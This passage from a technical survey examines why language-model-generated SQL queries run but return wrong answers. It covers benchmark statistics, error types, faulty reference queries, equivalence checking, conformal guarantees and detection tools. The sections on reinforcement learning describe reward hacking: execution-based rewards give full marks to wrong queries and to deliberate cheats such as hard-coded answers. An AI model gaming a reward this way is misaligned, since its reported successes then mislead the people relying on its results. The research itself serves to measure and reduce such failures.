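The most detailed counts come from a 2025 study in which Gong and colleagues collected the queries that four systems wrote for BIRD's 1,534 development questions. All four systems used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. One was a plain prompt with the schema, and the other three divided the task into steps, such as selecting tables before writing the query.

| System | Wrong queries | Wrong queries that ran | Share that ran |
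|---|---|---|---|
| CHESS | 497 | 490 | 98.6% |
| MAC-SQL | 631 | 601 | 95.2% |
| Plain prompt | 684 | 589 | 86.1% |
| DIN-SQL | 989 | 835 | 84.4% |

DIN-SQL, the weakest system, wrote 154 queries that failed to run, and CHESS, the best, wrote only seven. The proportional difference in silent errors, where a query runs but gives a wrong answer, was much smaller. DIN-SQL made 835 of these errors and CHESS made 490, which is almost a third of the questions. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the reference query's result. Some of BIRD's reference queries are faulty, so the true numbers are probably somewhat lower.

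Claude 3.5 Sonnet is an old model, but tests from 2026 show the same pattern. *ESQ-Bench* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) has 550 questions about six artificial databases that imitate those of large companies, with up to 177 tables each. The databases run on Oracle, whose SQL differs in many details from the SQLite that most benchmarks use. The counts below are derived from the paper's published results.

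| Model and prompt | Ran, right result | Ran, wrong result | No query that ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, question only | 239 | 75 | 236 |
| GPT-4o, with schema information | 307 | 182 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with schema information | 357 | 119 | 74 |

Giving GPT-4o the schema made 175 more of its queries run, which added 68 right answers and 107 silent errors, where a query runs but returns the wrong result. Mishra and colleagues point out that without the schema, the queries that ran mostly answered easier questions. On harder questions, the model invented names, which caused error messages. With the real names, it could write queries that ran, but they were often wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did better on both counts, but a quarter of its queries that ran still returned the wrong result.

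The paper also reports "silent divergence" in more than 90% of the queries whose results were right. The program that computes this figure flags almost any correct result if the SQL is written differently from the reference query, so the figure is not an error rate.

Some apparent silent errors come from the test itself. *DRL* (2026), a study of a system for company databases, reports a manual check of 50 GPT-4o queries that ran but failed the comparison with the reference. It attributes 40 of the failures to the model and the other 10 to an overly strict comparison, a questionable reference query or an ambiguous question. Of the model's mistakes, 17 were extra or missing columns, which a user might notice or not mind, and six used entirely the wrong table or subject area.

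Newer models rarely make execution errors that a retry can't fix. In *Querying an astronomical database using large language models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 received the error message whenever a query failed. Apart from timeouts, this fixed every execution error except one undefined column. It didn't help with semantic errors, because a query that runs but gives a wrong answer produces no error message to send back.

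Chen and colleagues' system, TAHOE, turned GPT-5.5's earlier mistakes into short hints for the prompt. With the hints, every query for the 113 Snowflake questions was valid, and the share with the right result rose from 61.95% to 79.42%. About one query in five still ran but returned the wrong result, even though TAHOE had learned its hints from the same 113 questions.

### The commonest mistakes

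Researchers sort silent errors in many ways. NL2SQL-Bugs, a collection described in *Semantic Layers for Reliable LLM-Powered Data Analytics*, has 31 subcategories. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler and more recent breakdown. In that study, four models specialised in SQL answered 508 reworded questions from Spider. The researchers ran the answers on many versions of each database and collected 742 different answers that failed on at least one. An AI reviewer, gpt-5.6-sol, judged 288 of these to be real errors of meaning.

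| Type of error | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong filter | 129 | 45% |
| Wrong join | 44 | 15% |
| Wrong aggregate, such as an average instead of a sum | 31 | 11% |
| Wrong grouping | 30 | 10% |
| Wrong combination of two result lists | 26 | 9% |
| Wrong order or limit | 19 | 7% |
| Wrong columns in the result | 9 | 3% |

The reviewer checked the answers twice, independently, and the two passes agreed in 95.6% of cases on whether an answer was a real error. Its labels are therefore consistent, but they could still be wrong, and human experts did not check the error types.

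*UniQL* (2026) also reports that wrong values and filters were the most common type of failure in seven SQL dialects, including SQLite, MySQL and ClickHouse. In *PolySQL* (2026), which tested 16 mostly older models, 61.2% of errors involved filters, joins or other logic, and only 7.7% involved a dialect's syntax or functions.

Filters probably fail so often because a question can contain several conditions, and the model has to get the column, the comparison and the value right for each. Suppose the manager wants the revenue up to and including 7 March:

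```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE status <> 'refunded' AND placed_on < '2026-03-07';
-- result: 80, should be 170
```

The query misses Ben's order from that day because the comparison should be `<=`. Miscopying a value is just as easy. In one of Gong and colleagues' examples, a model searched a chemistry database for the bond `TR_000_2_5` when the stored name was `TR000_2_5`.

A wrong join can repeat rows, as with the doubled total, or lose them. Counts are affected too. This query should return the number of orders Anna has placed:

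```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM orders AS o
JOIN order_items AS i ON i.order_id = o.id
WHERE o.customer_id = 1;
-- result: 3, should be 2
```

It counts order lines, and her first order has two.

Aggregates go wrong when the function works on the wrong unit. If the manager asks what the shop charged on average for each item it sold, `AVG(price)` looks natural:

```sql
SELECT AVG(price) FROM order_items;
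-- result: 81.25, should be 46.25
```

The query averages the four order lines and ignores the quantities. The shop sold eight items for 370 in all, or 46.25 each.

Grouping errors can stay hidden for a long time. This query adds up revenue for each customer:

```sql
SELECT c.name, SUM(o.total)
FROM orders AS o JOIN customers AS c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE o.status <> 'refunded'
GROUP BY c.name;
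```

With the current data, the query correctly returns 80 for Anna and 90 for Ben. But it groups by name, so if a second Anna orders something for 50, it merges the two customers and returns 130. Liu and colleagues found 65 errors where the query gave the same result as the reference on the benchmark's own database and a different result only on other versions of it. Of these, 24 were grouping errors and another 24 were wrong filters. A typical cause of the grouping errors was grouping by name instead of by customer number or a similar key.

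A query can also group too finely. When asked for the five cities with the lowest school enrolment, one model in Gong and colleagues' data grouped by both city and each school's enrolment. Its query ranked separate enrolment figures instead of each city's total.

### Ties and missing values

Some queries fail only on particular data. Suppose the manager asks which customer has placed the most paid orders:

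```sql
SELECT customer_id FROM orders
WHERE status = 'paid'
GROUP BY customer_id
ORDER BY COUNT(*) DESC LIMIT 1;
```

Anna and Ben have one paid order each, but `LIMIT 1` returns only one of them, and PostgreSQL may return either. Chen and colleagues use a similar query for a "top product" as their main example of a semantic error.

Missing values cause odder results. This query counts the customers who have never had a refund:

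```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers
WHERE id NOT IN (SELECT customer_id FROM orders
                 WHERE status = 'refunded');
```

It returns 1, for Ben. Now suppose the shop lets guests order without an account and refunds one of those orders. The order has no customer number, so the inner list contains a NULL. In SQL, comparing Ben's number with NULL gives neither true nor false, so `NOT IN` is never true and the count drops to 0. Writing the condition with `NOT EXISTS` avoids the problem. Mishra and colleagues use the two forms as an example of a plausible wrong query and its correct counterpart.

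### Rules that only the company knows

Spider's questions need no outside knowledge, so the breakdown of 288 errors has no category for missing business rules. In a company, they may be the biggest problem. Imagine that the shop's financial year starts in April and the manager asks for revenue in the first quarter of 2026:

```sql
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders
WHERE status <> 'refunded'
  AND placed_on >= '2026-01-01' AND placed_on < '2026-04-01';
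-- result: 170
```

For this company, the first quarter of 2026 runs from April to June, and the table contains no orders from those months.

Liao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *EntSQL*, built a benchmark of 1,066 questions from real questions at one company, on subjects such as finance and staff. They estimate that 96% of the questions need knowledge found in neither the question nor the schema. The best of eight systems was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could run and revise its queries, but it answered only 15.9% of the questions correctly when it had the company's documents.

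On a sample of 212 questions, Liao and colleagues compared Claude Code with human experts.

| | Question and schema | With full document | With the relevant rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 33.5% | 46.2% | 84.0% |
| Claude Code | 6.1% | 14.6% | 20.3% |

Without the rules, even experts got two thirds of the questions wrong, so skill in SQL can't replace knowing the rules. Given the right rules, the experts solved most of them. Claude Code improved much less, which suggests that it also had trouble turning a stated rule into SQL.

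The eight systems averaged 0.1% on the benchmark's 351 finance questions, even with the rules. A score so close to zero suggests that some reference queries depend on conventions the supplied rules leave out, so the benchmark may understate what the systems can do. Stronger models have also appeared since.

Liao and colleagues also classified 982 failures by one of the models, Qwen 3.6 Max. Wrong filters, including missing conditions, unneeded conditions and wrong codes, caused 54.6% of them. Another 14.4% used the wrong scope, such as the wrong reporting period or department, and 10.0% had the wrong aggregation. Syntax errors, faulty joins and several other types together made up the remaining 21%.

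### Why nobody notices

A wrong result usually looks like a right one. If the shop's query returns 160 instead of 80, the manager still sees a single, believable number. They asked because they didn't know the figure, so they have little to compare it with.

Silent errors usually return ordinary-looking results. One of Gong and colleagues' automatic checks flagged only 65 of CHESS's 490 silent errors for returning an empty table or a column full of zeros or NULLs. The other 425 (87%) returned ordinary values. For the weaker DIN-SQL, the check flagged 309 of 835 silent errors, and the other 63% returned ordinary values. Better systems therefore seem to make fewer of the errors that are easy to spot.

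A repeated mistake can also look reliable. If a monthly report always leaves out the refund condition, every month's figure is too high. As long as the refund rate hardly changes, the trend looks normal, and last month's wrong figure makes this month's look plausible.

Even people who can read SQL may overlook a missing condition, because nothing in the query shows that it is absent. They have to think of the refund rule themselves. Often nobody reads the query or its result. *Why, Where, How* (2026) points out that AI agents increasingly rely on generated SQL. An agent that receives a believable table will use it in its next step.

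Training can leave such mistakes in place. Many recent systems use reinforcement learning that rewards the model when its query returns the same result as the reference query. *Reward Blindness* (Nair, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that if queries with a certain error earn the same average reward as queries without it, training does not systematically make the error rarer. In the paper's simulation, join errors that never changed the result still occurred in 20% of queries after 2,000 training steps, as they had at the start. Filter errors, which usually changed the result, fell from 30% to 0.4%.

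The simulation used a very simple model with two kinds of error, not a real language model, but the reasoning also applies to the shop. If the training data contained only orders with a single line, like Ben's, the join that doubles Anna's total would earn full reward. The model would then use the same kind of join on databases where it gives wrong answers.

### When an empty result is dangerous

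An empty answer to the revenue question would probably make the manager suspicious, because the shop does have German customers. In a security search, an empty result is what the analyst expects and hopes for. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether a suspicious address has logged in:

```sql
SELECT * FROM logins
WHERE address = '203.0.113.7' AND outcome = 'Success';
```

If the log stores `success` in lower case and the query capitalizes it, the query finds nothing even when the intruder has logged in. Using the wrong time zone or a similarly named column would have the same effect. Such mistakes are realistic, because the search values in Muzammil and colleagues' KQL queries overlapped little with those the practitioners used.

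Analysts don't learn from experience to distrust empty results, because nearly all of them are correct. In an invented example, ten of 1,000 searches concern a real intrusion, and a faulty query returns nothing in two of those ten cases. The analyst then sees 992 empty results, of which 990 are correct. An analyst who trusts them all is right 99.8% of the time but misses a fifth of the intrusions.

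### Questions with more than one right query

Unlike the questions discussed so far, some have no single right answer. Gong and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for total sales last quarter when the table has separate columns for gross and net sales. Either column gives a reasonable answer. The data can also be ambiguous, for instance when a database contains both a `dept` and a `department` table.

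Saparina and Lapata (2024), in *AMBROSIA*, built a benchmark of ambiguous questions, each with its possible interpretations and a query for every one. They cover three kinds of ambiguity, and the shop's data can illustrate all of them:

| Kind | Question | One reading | Another reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which products did every customer buy? | Each customer's own list: lamp, bulb and desk for Anna, chair for Ben | Only products that all customers bought: none |
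| Attachment | Which lamps and chairs over 50 do we sell? | Both kinds must cost over 50: the chair | Only chairs must cost over 50: the lamp and the chair |
| Vagueness | How big was order 10? | 80 in money | Six items |

Saparina and Lapata generated the databases so that each question stays ambiguous even to a reader who knows the tables and their contents, so adding more schema information to the prompt doesn't help. Even the most advanced models of 2024 struggled to recognise that a question was ambiguous and to work out its readings. Newer models may well do better, but a model that identifies both readings still can't determine which one the user meant.

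Ambiguity is common in ordinary benchmarks too. The AI reviewer attributed 184 of the 742 failed answers that Liu and colleagues examined, about a quarter, to ambiguous questions. Typical ambiguities were whether to list all the winners of a tie, whether to remove duplicates, and whether "name" meant a first name or a full name. Similarly, the query with `LIMIT 1` is wrong only if the manager wanted every customer tied for the highest count.

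A missing business rule can look like ambiguity. A model without the shop's definition of "revenue" could interpret the word in several ways, but the shop uses only one, so writing the definition down solves the problem. A question about the "size" of order 10 is truly ambiguous, and a written definition can't resolve it, because a manager may mean the order's value in money on one occasion and the number of items on another.

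TAHOE, a system by Chen and colleagues, can store several interpretations of the same phrase and rank them by how recently it learned them and how often they have led to correct results. It can also keep separate rules for each user, which should work for people who always mean the same thing by a phrase. A user who wants the less common interpretation would still get a valid query and a believable answer to a different question. Chen and colleagues have not yet tested the part that would learn from users' corrections.

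## Measuring whether generated queries are correct

A team can measure a Text-to-SQL system in several ways, from a cheap syntax check to a review by experts.

| Measure | A query passes if | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Parse rate | it parses | Invented tables and columns |
| Schema validity | its names exist and its types fit | Division by zero, timeouts |
| Execution success | the database runs it | The answer |
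| Execution accuracy | its result equals the reference query's on one database | A match by coincidence, a faulty reference query |
| Agreement on several databases | the results match on all of them | A difference that none of the databases reveals, a faulty reference query |
| Expert judgement | a person who knows SQL and the data finds that it answers the question | The expert's reading of an unclear question |

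A query has to pass each of the first four checks to reach the next, so the number that pass each check shows where queries fail. Expert judgement is separate because an expert may accept an answer that failed a comparison of results.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SQLStructEval*, calculate accuracy both over all generated queries and over only those that ran. The two figures can move in opposite directions. In the ESQ-Bench tests, for example, schema information helped GPT-4o answer more questions correctly, but the share of correct queries among those that ran fell from 76% to 63%. Users see only the queries that ran, so the second figure measures how far they can trust an answer.

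### A match by coincidence

Execution accuracy relies on one database, so a wrong query passes if its mistake happens not to affect the stored data. Here is the revenue query without its date conditions:

```sql
SELECT SUM(o.total)
FROM orders AS o
JOIN customers AS c ON c.id = o.customer_id
WHERE c.country = 'DE'
  AND o.status <> 'refunded';
-- result: 80
```

All of Anna's orders are from March, so the generated query returns 80 and counts as correct. If she places a paid order for 50 in April, the correct query still returns 80, but the generated one returns 130.

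Such coincidences are more likely when a question concerns few rows. In *Single-Database Rewards Are Hackable*, Rai, Singh and Aggarwal (2026) generated artificial shop databases and ran queries with realistic mistakes on them. With 50 customers, 29.2% of the faulty queries returned the right result, compared with 0.8% with 500 customers. Company databases are larger, but a question about one city or product may still depend on a few rows.

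Whether a query passes also depends on how a program compares the two results. BIRD's official procedure ignores duplicate rows, so if the manager asks who has placed an order and the query lists Anna twice, the answer still passes. Other comparisons are too strict. Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* that a request for "a list of customers" could reasonably return numbers, names or both. Their software accepts several reference queries per question and can ignore missing or extra columns. It can also leave out matches between two empty results, since many wrong filters would return no rows.

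### Testing on many databases

A more reliable test runs the generated query and the reference query on a set of databases, called a test suite, and requires their results to match on every database. *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020) introduces a way to build such a suite before seeing any model's queries.

Their program makes small changes to the reference query, one at a time, such as replacing `>=` with `>`, changing a number or text value, swapping a column, or dropping a condition. Dropping a date condition from the revenue query, for example, gives a query much like the faulty one above. The program then fills databases with random values that fit the column types and preserve the links between tables. It also includes values from the reference query and close variants of them, because these often expose mistakes. It keeps a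 database only if an altered query returns a different result from the reference query on it, after returning the same result on every earlier database.

For Spider's development questions, the program produced an average of 94 altered queries per reference query. About 5% of them went undetected on Spider's own databases, compared with less than 1% on 1,000 random databases per schema. Most of the queries that the random databases missed meant the same as the reference query. The final suite has 695 databases, and running the reference queries on all of them took 75 minutes, up from 1.2. When Zhong and colleagues applied the suite to 21 systems, measured accuracy fell by an average of 6.5 percentage points, and by 11 points on the hardest questions.

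Random data can also make a correct query fail. In the shop, an order's total always equals the sum of quantity times price over its lines, so a query can use either to calculate revenue. A random database fills the columns independently, so the two methods give different results. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge this problem and recommend that benchmark builders state how to generate valid data.

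*SynSQL* (Habibollah and Rafiei, 2026) uses a language model to write the test data from the question and the schema, which should make the data more realistic. GPT-5.4 scored 40.0% on 135 questions from Spider 2.0. When its queries also had to match the reference queries' results on the generated databases, the score fell to between 26% and 30%, depending on the model that wrote the data. However, about a fifth of the reference queries returned nothing on these databases, so the test was weak for those questions.

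### Why no program can always decide

Even a large test suite shows only that two queries agree on the databases it contains. Two queries are equivalent if they return the same result on every possible database. No program can decide this for all pairs of SQL queries.

No program can decide, for every pair of SQL queries, whether the two return the same results on every database. Such a program could solve the halting problem, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine, for every other program, whether it will ever stop. A table can record a program's run, with one row for the contents of each memory cell at each step. A SQL query can check whether the table holds a complete and correct record, from the first step to the last, and return a row only if it does. This query and one that always returns nothing differ on some database if and only if a complete record can exist,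 which means that the program stops. Deciding whether the two queries are equivalent would therefore also decide whether the program stops.

If two queries differ, a search through larger and larger databases will eventually find one that proves it. If they are equivalent, the search never ends. Bounded checking makes the task finite by limiting every table to at most $K$ rows and asking whether

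$$Q_1(D) = Q_2(D) \quad \text{for every database } D \text{ within that limit}$$

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) applies this to Text-to-SQL by searching for a small database on which two queries return different results. The tool treats every cell of the database as an unknown, translates both queries into logical conditions, and adds the condition that their results differ. A solver, a program that looks for values satisfying such conditions, then either finds a database or proves that none exists within the row limit, which SpotIt raises from one row per table to five. When the solver finds a database, SpotIt runs both queries on it to confirm the difference.

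One row per table is enough to expose the missing date conditions. If the only customer is German and has a single paid order for 50 in April, the correct query returns NULL and the faulty one returns 50.

A confirmed database on which two queries return different results proves that they differ, but a search that finds none shows only that they agree on small databases. For example, `LIMIT 10` and `LIMIT 20` give the same result until a table has more than ten rows. Klopfenstein and colleagues found few additional differences when they allowed more than three rows, though this may partly reflect the kinds of question in BIRD. SpotIt also doesn't support every SQL feature, so it could handle 94% to 97% of the query pairs on BIRD but only 51% to 61% on a set of harder Spider 2.0 questions.

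Ten systems scored 10 to 14 percentage points lower on BIRD's development questions when a query counted as correct only if SpotIt's search also found no difference between it and the reference query. The leading system fell from 71.3% to 57.8% and from first place to fourth. These lower scores aren't necessarily more accurate, because the reference queries can be wrong. Klopfenstein and colleagues examined 50 of the leading system's queries that SpotIt had distinguished from the reference. The reference query was wrong in more than half of these cases, the generated query was wrong in 26%, and the question was ambiguous in 10%.

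### Faulty reference queries

If the person who writes the reference query for the revenue question forgets about refunds, the query returns 280. The benchmark then marks the correct answer, 80, as wrong and gives credit to any system that makes the same mistake. Testing on more databases can't correct this, because the faulty query still produces the expected answer for each one.

In one of BIRD's medical questions, the reference query should exclude two test results, `'-'` and `'+-'`, but its condition is `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`. SQLite treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the query excludes only the first. All ten systems wrote queries that differed from this one but returned the same results on BIRD's own data. SpotIt found 36 questions where every system's query passed BIRD's test but gave a different result from the reference query on another database. Klopfenstein and colleagues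 judged the reference faulty in 31 of them and the systems wrong in only two.

Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, report a larger audit. An AI agent ran test queries to check each question, its notes and its reference query. SQL experts then decided whether the problems it flagged were real and looked for similar ones elsewhere. They found errors in 263 of 498 questions (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection of BIRD's development questions, and in 76 of 121 (62.8%) from Spider 2.0-Snow.

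These rates include ambiguous questions and wrong notes as well as wrong queries. More than half of the faulty examples in each set involved a misunderstanding of the data or schema. For example, one BIRD database stores several budget rows per event, and some reference queries fail to add them up. In Spider 2.0-Snow, one reference query swaps longitude and latitude. The audit used a version of Spider 2.0-Snow from before its maintainers updated the reference queries in October 2025, so the current error rate may be lower.

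To measure how errors in BIRD affect rankings, the researchers drew 100 random questions from its development set, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 systems on both versions. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to joint first. MAC-SQL rose from 14th to fifth, while OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to 11th. In 12 cases, correcting only the reference query changed CHESS's result from wrong to right. Five of those reference queries had counted duplicates by mistake.

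With only 100 questions, some changes in rank could be due to chance. However, the ranking on the uncorrected 100 questions was close to the ranking on the whole development set, with a rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean the same order). The ranking on the corrected questions had a correlation of only 0.32 with the uncorrected ranking. Jin and Zhu's results are strong evidence that a gap of a few points on BIRD is a poor reason to choose one system over another.

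### A promise of at most 10% wrong answers

Measurement errors also affect systems that decline to answer when they are unsure. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested a conformal certificate, a method meant to guarantee that wrong answers stay at or below 10%.

For each question, the model writes 50 queries, and a program groups the ones that return the same result. The share of queries in the largest group is the confidence score. If the score reaches a threshold, the system answers with a query from that group; otherwise it abstains.

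The threshold comes from a set of calibration questions, for which a test has already labelled the system's answers as right or wrong. With $n$ such questions, let $W(\lambda)$ be the number that the system would answer wrongly at threshold $\lambda$. The method chooses the lowest threshold for which

$$\frac{W(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le 0.10$$

Calibration used 254 of Spider-Realistic's 508 questions, so the threshold could allow up to 24 wrong answers on them. The theory then guarantees at most a 10% chance of returning a wrong answer to a new question drawn in the same way. Abstentions don't count as wrong answers, so a system that answers only half of its questions can stay within this limit even if 20% of its answers are wrong.

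The guarantee holds only for the definition of "wrong" that produced the labels. Liu and colleagues calibrated their four SQL models with Spider's ordinary databases, as similar systems do. They then measured the share of the remaining questions that received a wrong answer (the risk), using both the ordinary databases and Zhong and colleagues' test suite. For two of the models, two SQL experts also judged every distinct answer from one run.

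| Model | Risk by ordinary databases | Risk by test suite | Risk by experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwai-AutoSQL-14B | 10.0% | 18.1% | – |
| OmniSQL-32B | 9.5% | 19.0% | – |
| Kwai-AutoSQL-32B | 9.8% | 20.3% | 17.2% |
| XiYanSQL-QwenCoder-32B | 9.9% | 13.0% | 20.0% |

The first two rows are averages of three runs, and the other two come from the run that the experts judged. When tested on the ordinary databases, every model met the guarantee. The experts found that the two models they examined answered 17.2% and 20.0% of the questions incorrectly. The test suite's estimate of the risk was three percentage points too high for the Kwai model and seven too low for XiYanSQL, so a stricter test does not necessarily give a safer estimate.

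The experts had to run the queries and could see neither the reference query nor the results of the two tests. They agreed with each other on whether an answer was right in 97.9% of 1,028 cases. They judged 17.7% of the XiYanSQL answers that the test suite accepted to be wrong, and 15.1% of the Kwai model's. Of the answers it rejected, they judged only 36.8% and 36.3% wrong, respectively. The suite's verdicts matched theirs slightly less often than those from the ordinary databases did.

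Faulty reference queries explain part of the disagreement. From a separate review by two other experts, Liu and colleagues estimated that 17.5% of the 508 questions have a faulty reference query, with a margin of about five points. One such query searches for the first name `'timmothy'` where the database has `'Timmothy'`, so it returns nothing. Another sorts fuel consumption as text instead of numbers, so it returns Citroën as the most economical car instead of Mazda.

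Using the test suite for both grouping and calibration lowered the experts' estimate of the risk by 1.4 to 4.6 points. Almost all of the reduction came from the system declining different questions, since it returned the same SQL in 97.1% of cases.

The choice of test also affected which confidence score looked best. Every score based on groups of results looked better when the same test formed the groups and labelled the answers. For XiYanSQL, the suite-based score was 8.3 points ahead at ranking right answers above wrong ones when the test suite labelled the answers. With the experts' labels, the lead was 1.5 points and could have been chance. For the Kwai model, the lead fell less, from 9.2 points to 7.0.

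The expert figures cover one run of each of two models, and all four models derive from Alibaba's Qwen family, so the size of the error may well differ elsewhere. But any company that calibrates a threshold on flawed labels faces the same problem.

### Training on execution results

When execution accuracy is the reward in reinforcement learning, its scoring errors affect training, which makes queries with above-average rewards more likely and those with below-average rewards less likely.

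The "Reward Blindness" theorem of Nair and colleagues follows from this. Let $R$ be a query's reward, $b$ the average reward, and $A = R - b$ the advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages the query. If queries with error $e$ earn the same average reward as queries without it, then

$$\mathbb{E}[A \mid e] = \mathbb{E}[A \mid \text{no } e] = 0$$

The error can still become rarer by chance, or because it tends to occur together with another error that does lower the reward.

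Training does reduce errors that sometimes change a query's result. In Nair and colleagues' simulation, when 30% of join errors changed the result, the join error rate fell from 20% to 5.4% after 500 training steps. Adding a direct check for join errors to the reward lowered the rate to 2.1%, or 3.3% when the check often made mistakes. Some of the errors that remain after training would be harmless in practice, such as an unneeded join that slows a query down but never changes its result. The dangerous errors are those that don't change the result on the training data but would on other data.

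Rai and colleagues trained a model and found that it earned full reward for an incorrect query. Asked how many customers had bought groceries, the model counted orders instead. Each buyer had placed one order in a database like those used in training, so both counts were 10. In an altered copy of the database, the correct answer was 12, but the query returned 15.

Rai and colleagues tested the ordinary reward on 1,814 queries with realistic mistakes, and 29.5% received full marks. It also rewarded 54.1% of 2,839 deliberate cheats, which included fixed answers like `SELECT 80;`. Also requiring a match on two hidden, altered copies of the database cut these rates to 16.8% and 1.9%, and all 2,847 correct queries still passed. Testing on a single larger database caught many of the realistic mistakes but none of the fixed answers.

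Training with the altered copies did not clearly help. Over three runs, an average of 8.4% of the model's answers were right on all five test databases, compared with 11.7% after training with the ordinary reward. In one run the altered copies gave the better result, so the difference may be chance. The two rewards disagreed on only about 5 to 7% of the queries during training, so the model had few chances to learn anything different from the better reward. The study used a small model with 3.35 billion parameters, and a longer run or harder questions might give a different result.

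### A protocol for a company's own database

Public benchmarks can't measure how well a system handles a company's own tables and rules, so the company needs its own test. A few hundred questions are enough to start. With 300 questions and 90% accuracy, the margin of error is about 3.4 points.

1. Collect real questions from the people who will use the system, including some that the database can't answer. Write down the intended meaning of each, such as whether revenue includes refunds. If two readings are reasonable, keep a reference query for both.

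2. Have two people write each reference query independently and compare the results, ideally with a figure from a trusted report. BIRD's makers also used two annotators, so a further check is worthwhile. Run every reference query and inspect any that returns nothing, compares numbers stored as text, or joins tables without a condition. Then run several different models and review the questions on which most of them disagree with the reference. An AI reviewer can help here: Jin and Zhu's cost 44 cents per BIRD question, and 83% of the problems it flagged were real.

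3. Freeze a copy of the real data so that results stay comparable, and make a few altered copies. Fu and colleagues describe a method that also works for this. Take the relevant tables and the rows they link to, then duplicate rows under new keys, change values near the limits in the query, and add rows on the "many" side of a link. Keep a copy only if it obeys the database's constraints and separates a right query from a wrong one. It should also obey the company's unwritten rules, such as that an order's lines add up to its total.

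For the shop, each of these changes exposes a different mistake:

| Change to the data | Question | Correct result | Mistake | Wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna places a paid order for 50 on 10 April | German revenue in March | 80 | No date conditions | 130 |
| Anna places a paid order for 60 on 1 April | German revenue in March | 80 | `<=` instead of `<` for the end date | 140 |
| Ben's order has two lines, for 60 and 30 | French revenue in March | 90 | Unneeded join to `order_items` | 180 |

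The last change alters the number of rows behind the revenue but leaves the revenue the same. *Bounded Semantic Planning and Deterministic Compilation for Reliable Enterprise Text-to-SQL* (2026) recommends this kind of change for finding double counts, because the right answer is known in advance.

4. Run every generated query with read-only access and a time limit. Count separately the queries that don't parse, use invalid names, fail while running, return a wrong result or return a right one, and count the questions that the system declines. Compare duplicate rows as well, and compare the order of rows only if the question asks for one. Decide before the test whether extra columns are acceptable.

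5. Ask people who know the business to judge a random sample of the answers without seeing the reference query or the test's verdict. The sample should include answers that the test accepted and answers that it rejected, because Liu and colleagues found many errors on both sides. Suppose the test accepts 80% of the answers. If the experts find 90% of the accepted ones and 30% of the rejected ones correct, the estimated accuracy is

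$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$$

6. Keep some questions and all the altered copies away from anyone who adjusts the prompts or trains the model. Repeat the test whenever the model, the schema or a business definition changes, and update the reference queries first. If the shop starts to count refunds differently, yesterday's right answers become wrong ones.

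## Checking a query before its answer is used

A benchmark can measure how often a system goes wrong, but a manager's new question has no reference query. A check on the generated query can use only the question, the query itself, the data and any definitions the company has written down. Three faulty versions of the revenue query make good test cases because they all run. One leaves out the refund condition and returns 280, one adds the join to `order_items` and returns 160, and one searches for `'Germany'` and returns NULL.

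### Rules over the query and the data

The cheapest checks are ordinary programs that parse the query and run small tests on the database. SQLens, the system that Gong and colleagues built, has nine such detectors. Its empty-filter detector takes each comparison between a column and a fixed value and runs it separately:

```sql
SELECT COUNT(*) FROM customers WHERE country = 'Germany';
-- result: 0
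```

No customer matches this condition, so the detector flags it. The flag shows the user or the model which part of the query to correct, which a NULL result alone doesn't.

The needless-join detector works out which tables the query needs and flags any others. It collects every column the query uses outside its join conditions, then uses the schema's links to find the smallest connected set of tables that contains those columns. In the query that returns 160, the columns all belong to `orders` and `customers`, which link directly, so the detector flags `order_items`. It would also flag the French version, which happens to return the right total of 90, because it checks the query's structure and not its result.

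The abnormal-result detector, which looks for empty results and for columns of only zeros or NULLs, would also catch the search for `'Germany'`.

None of the nine detectors would flag the query that returns 280, because each filter matches some rows, both tables are needed, and 280 is a plausible number. A program could catch the error only with a rule written for this shop.

Gong and colleagues tested each detector on BIRD. In the table, precision is the share of flagged queries that were wrong, and recall is the share of the system's silent errors that the detector flagged.

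| Detector | CHESS: precision | CHESS: recall | DIN-SQL: precision | DIN-SQL: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal result | 98.5% | 13.3% | 99.7% | 37.0% |
| Empty filter | 81.3% | 10.6% | 96.1% | 46.8% |
| Needless join | 55.1% | 8.8% | 73.9% | 15.6% |
| Similar table exists | 63.3% | 6.3% | 73.1% | 4.6% |
| Value occurs in several columns | 38.9% | 5.7% | 66.2% | 5.9% |

About 32% of CHESS's queries that ran were wrong, so flagging queries at random would give a precision of about 32%. The check for values that occur in several columns is barely more precise than that. The check for needless joins raises false alarms because many such joins are harmless, such as a join from `orders` to `customers` in a query for the shop's total revenue. A stricter rule could flag only joins that repeat the rows being added up.

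The near-perfect precision of the abnormal-result check is probably due in part to BIRD, whose questions nearly always have an answer in the data. In a security log, where most correct searches find nothing, the same check would raise constant false alarms.

SQLens combines the nine detectors with five judgements from a language model. It uses how often the signals agree to estimate how reliable each one is, without needing correct answers, and trains a classifier on the result. For CHESS, the combination caught 44.7% of the silent errors with a precision of 52.5%, flagging roughly 220 of the 490 wrong queries and 200 of the 1,037 correct ones.

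### Asking the model to judge its own query

SQLens uses a model to make five judgements about a query, one of which is whether it contradicts a definition the company has supplied. This check could catch the missing refund condition if the refund rule is written down. But a model that overlooked the rule when writing the query may overlook it again when checking. On CHESS's queries, the check found only six silent errors.

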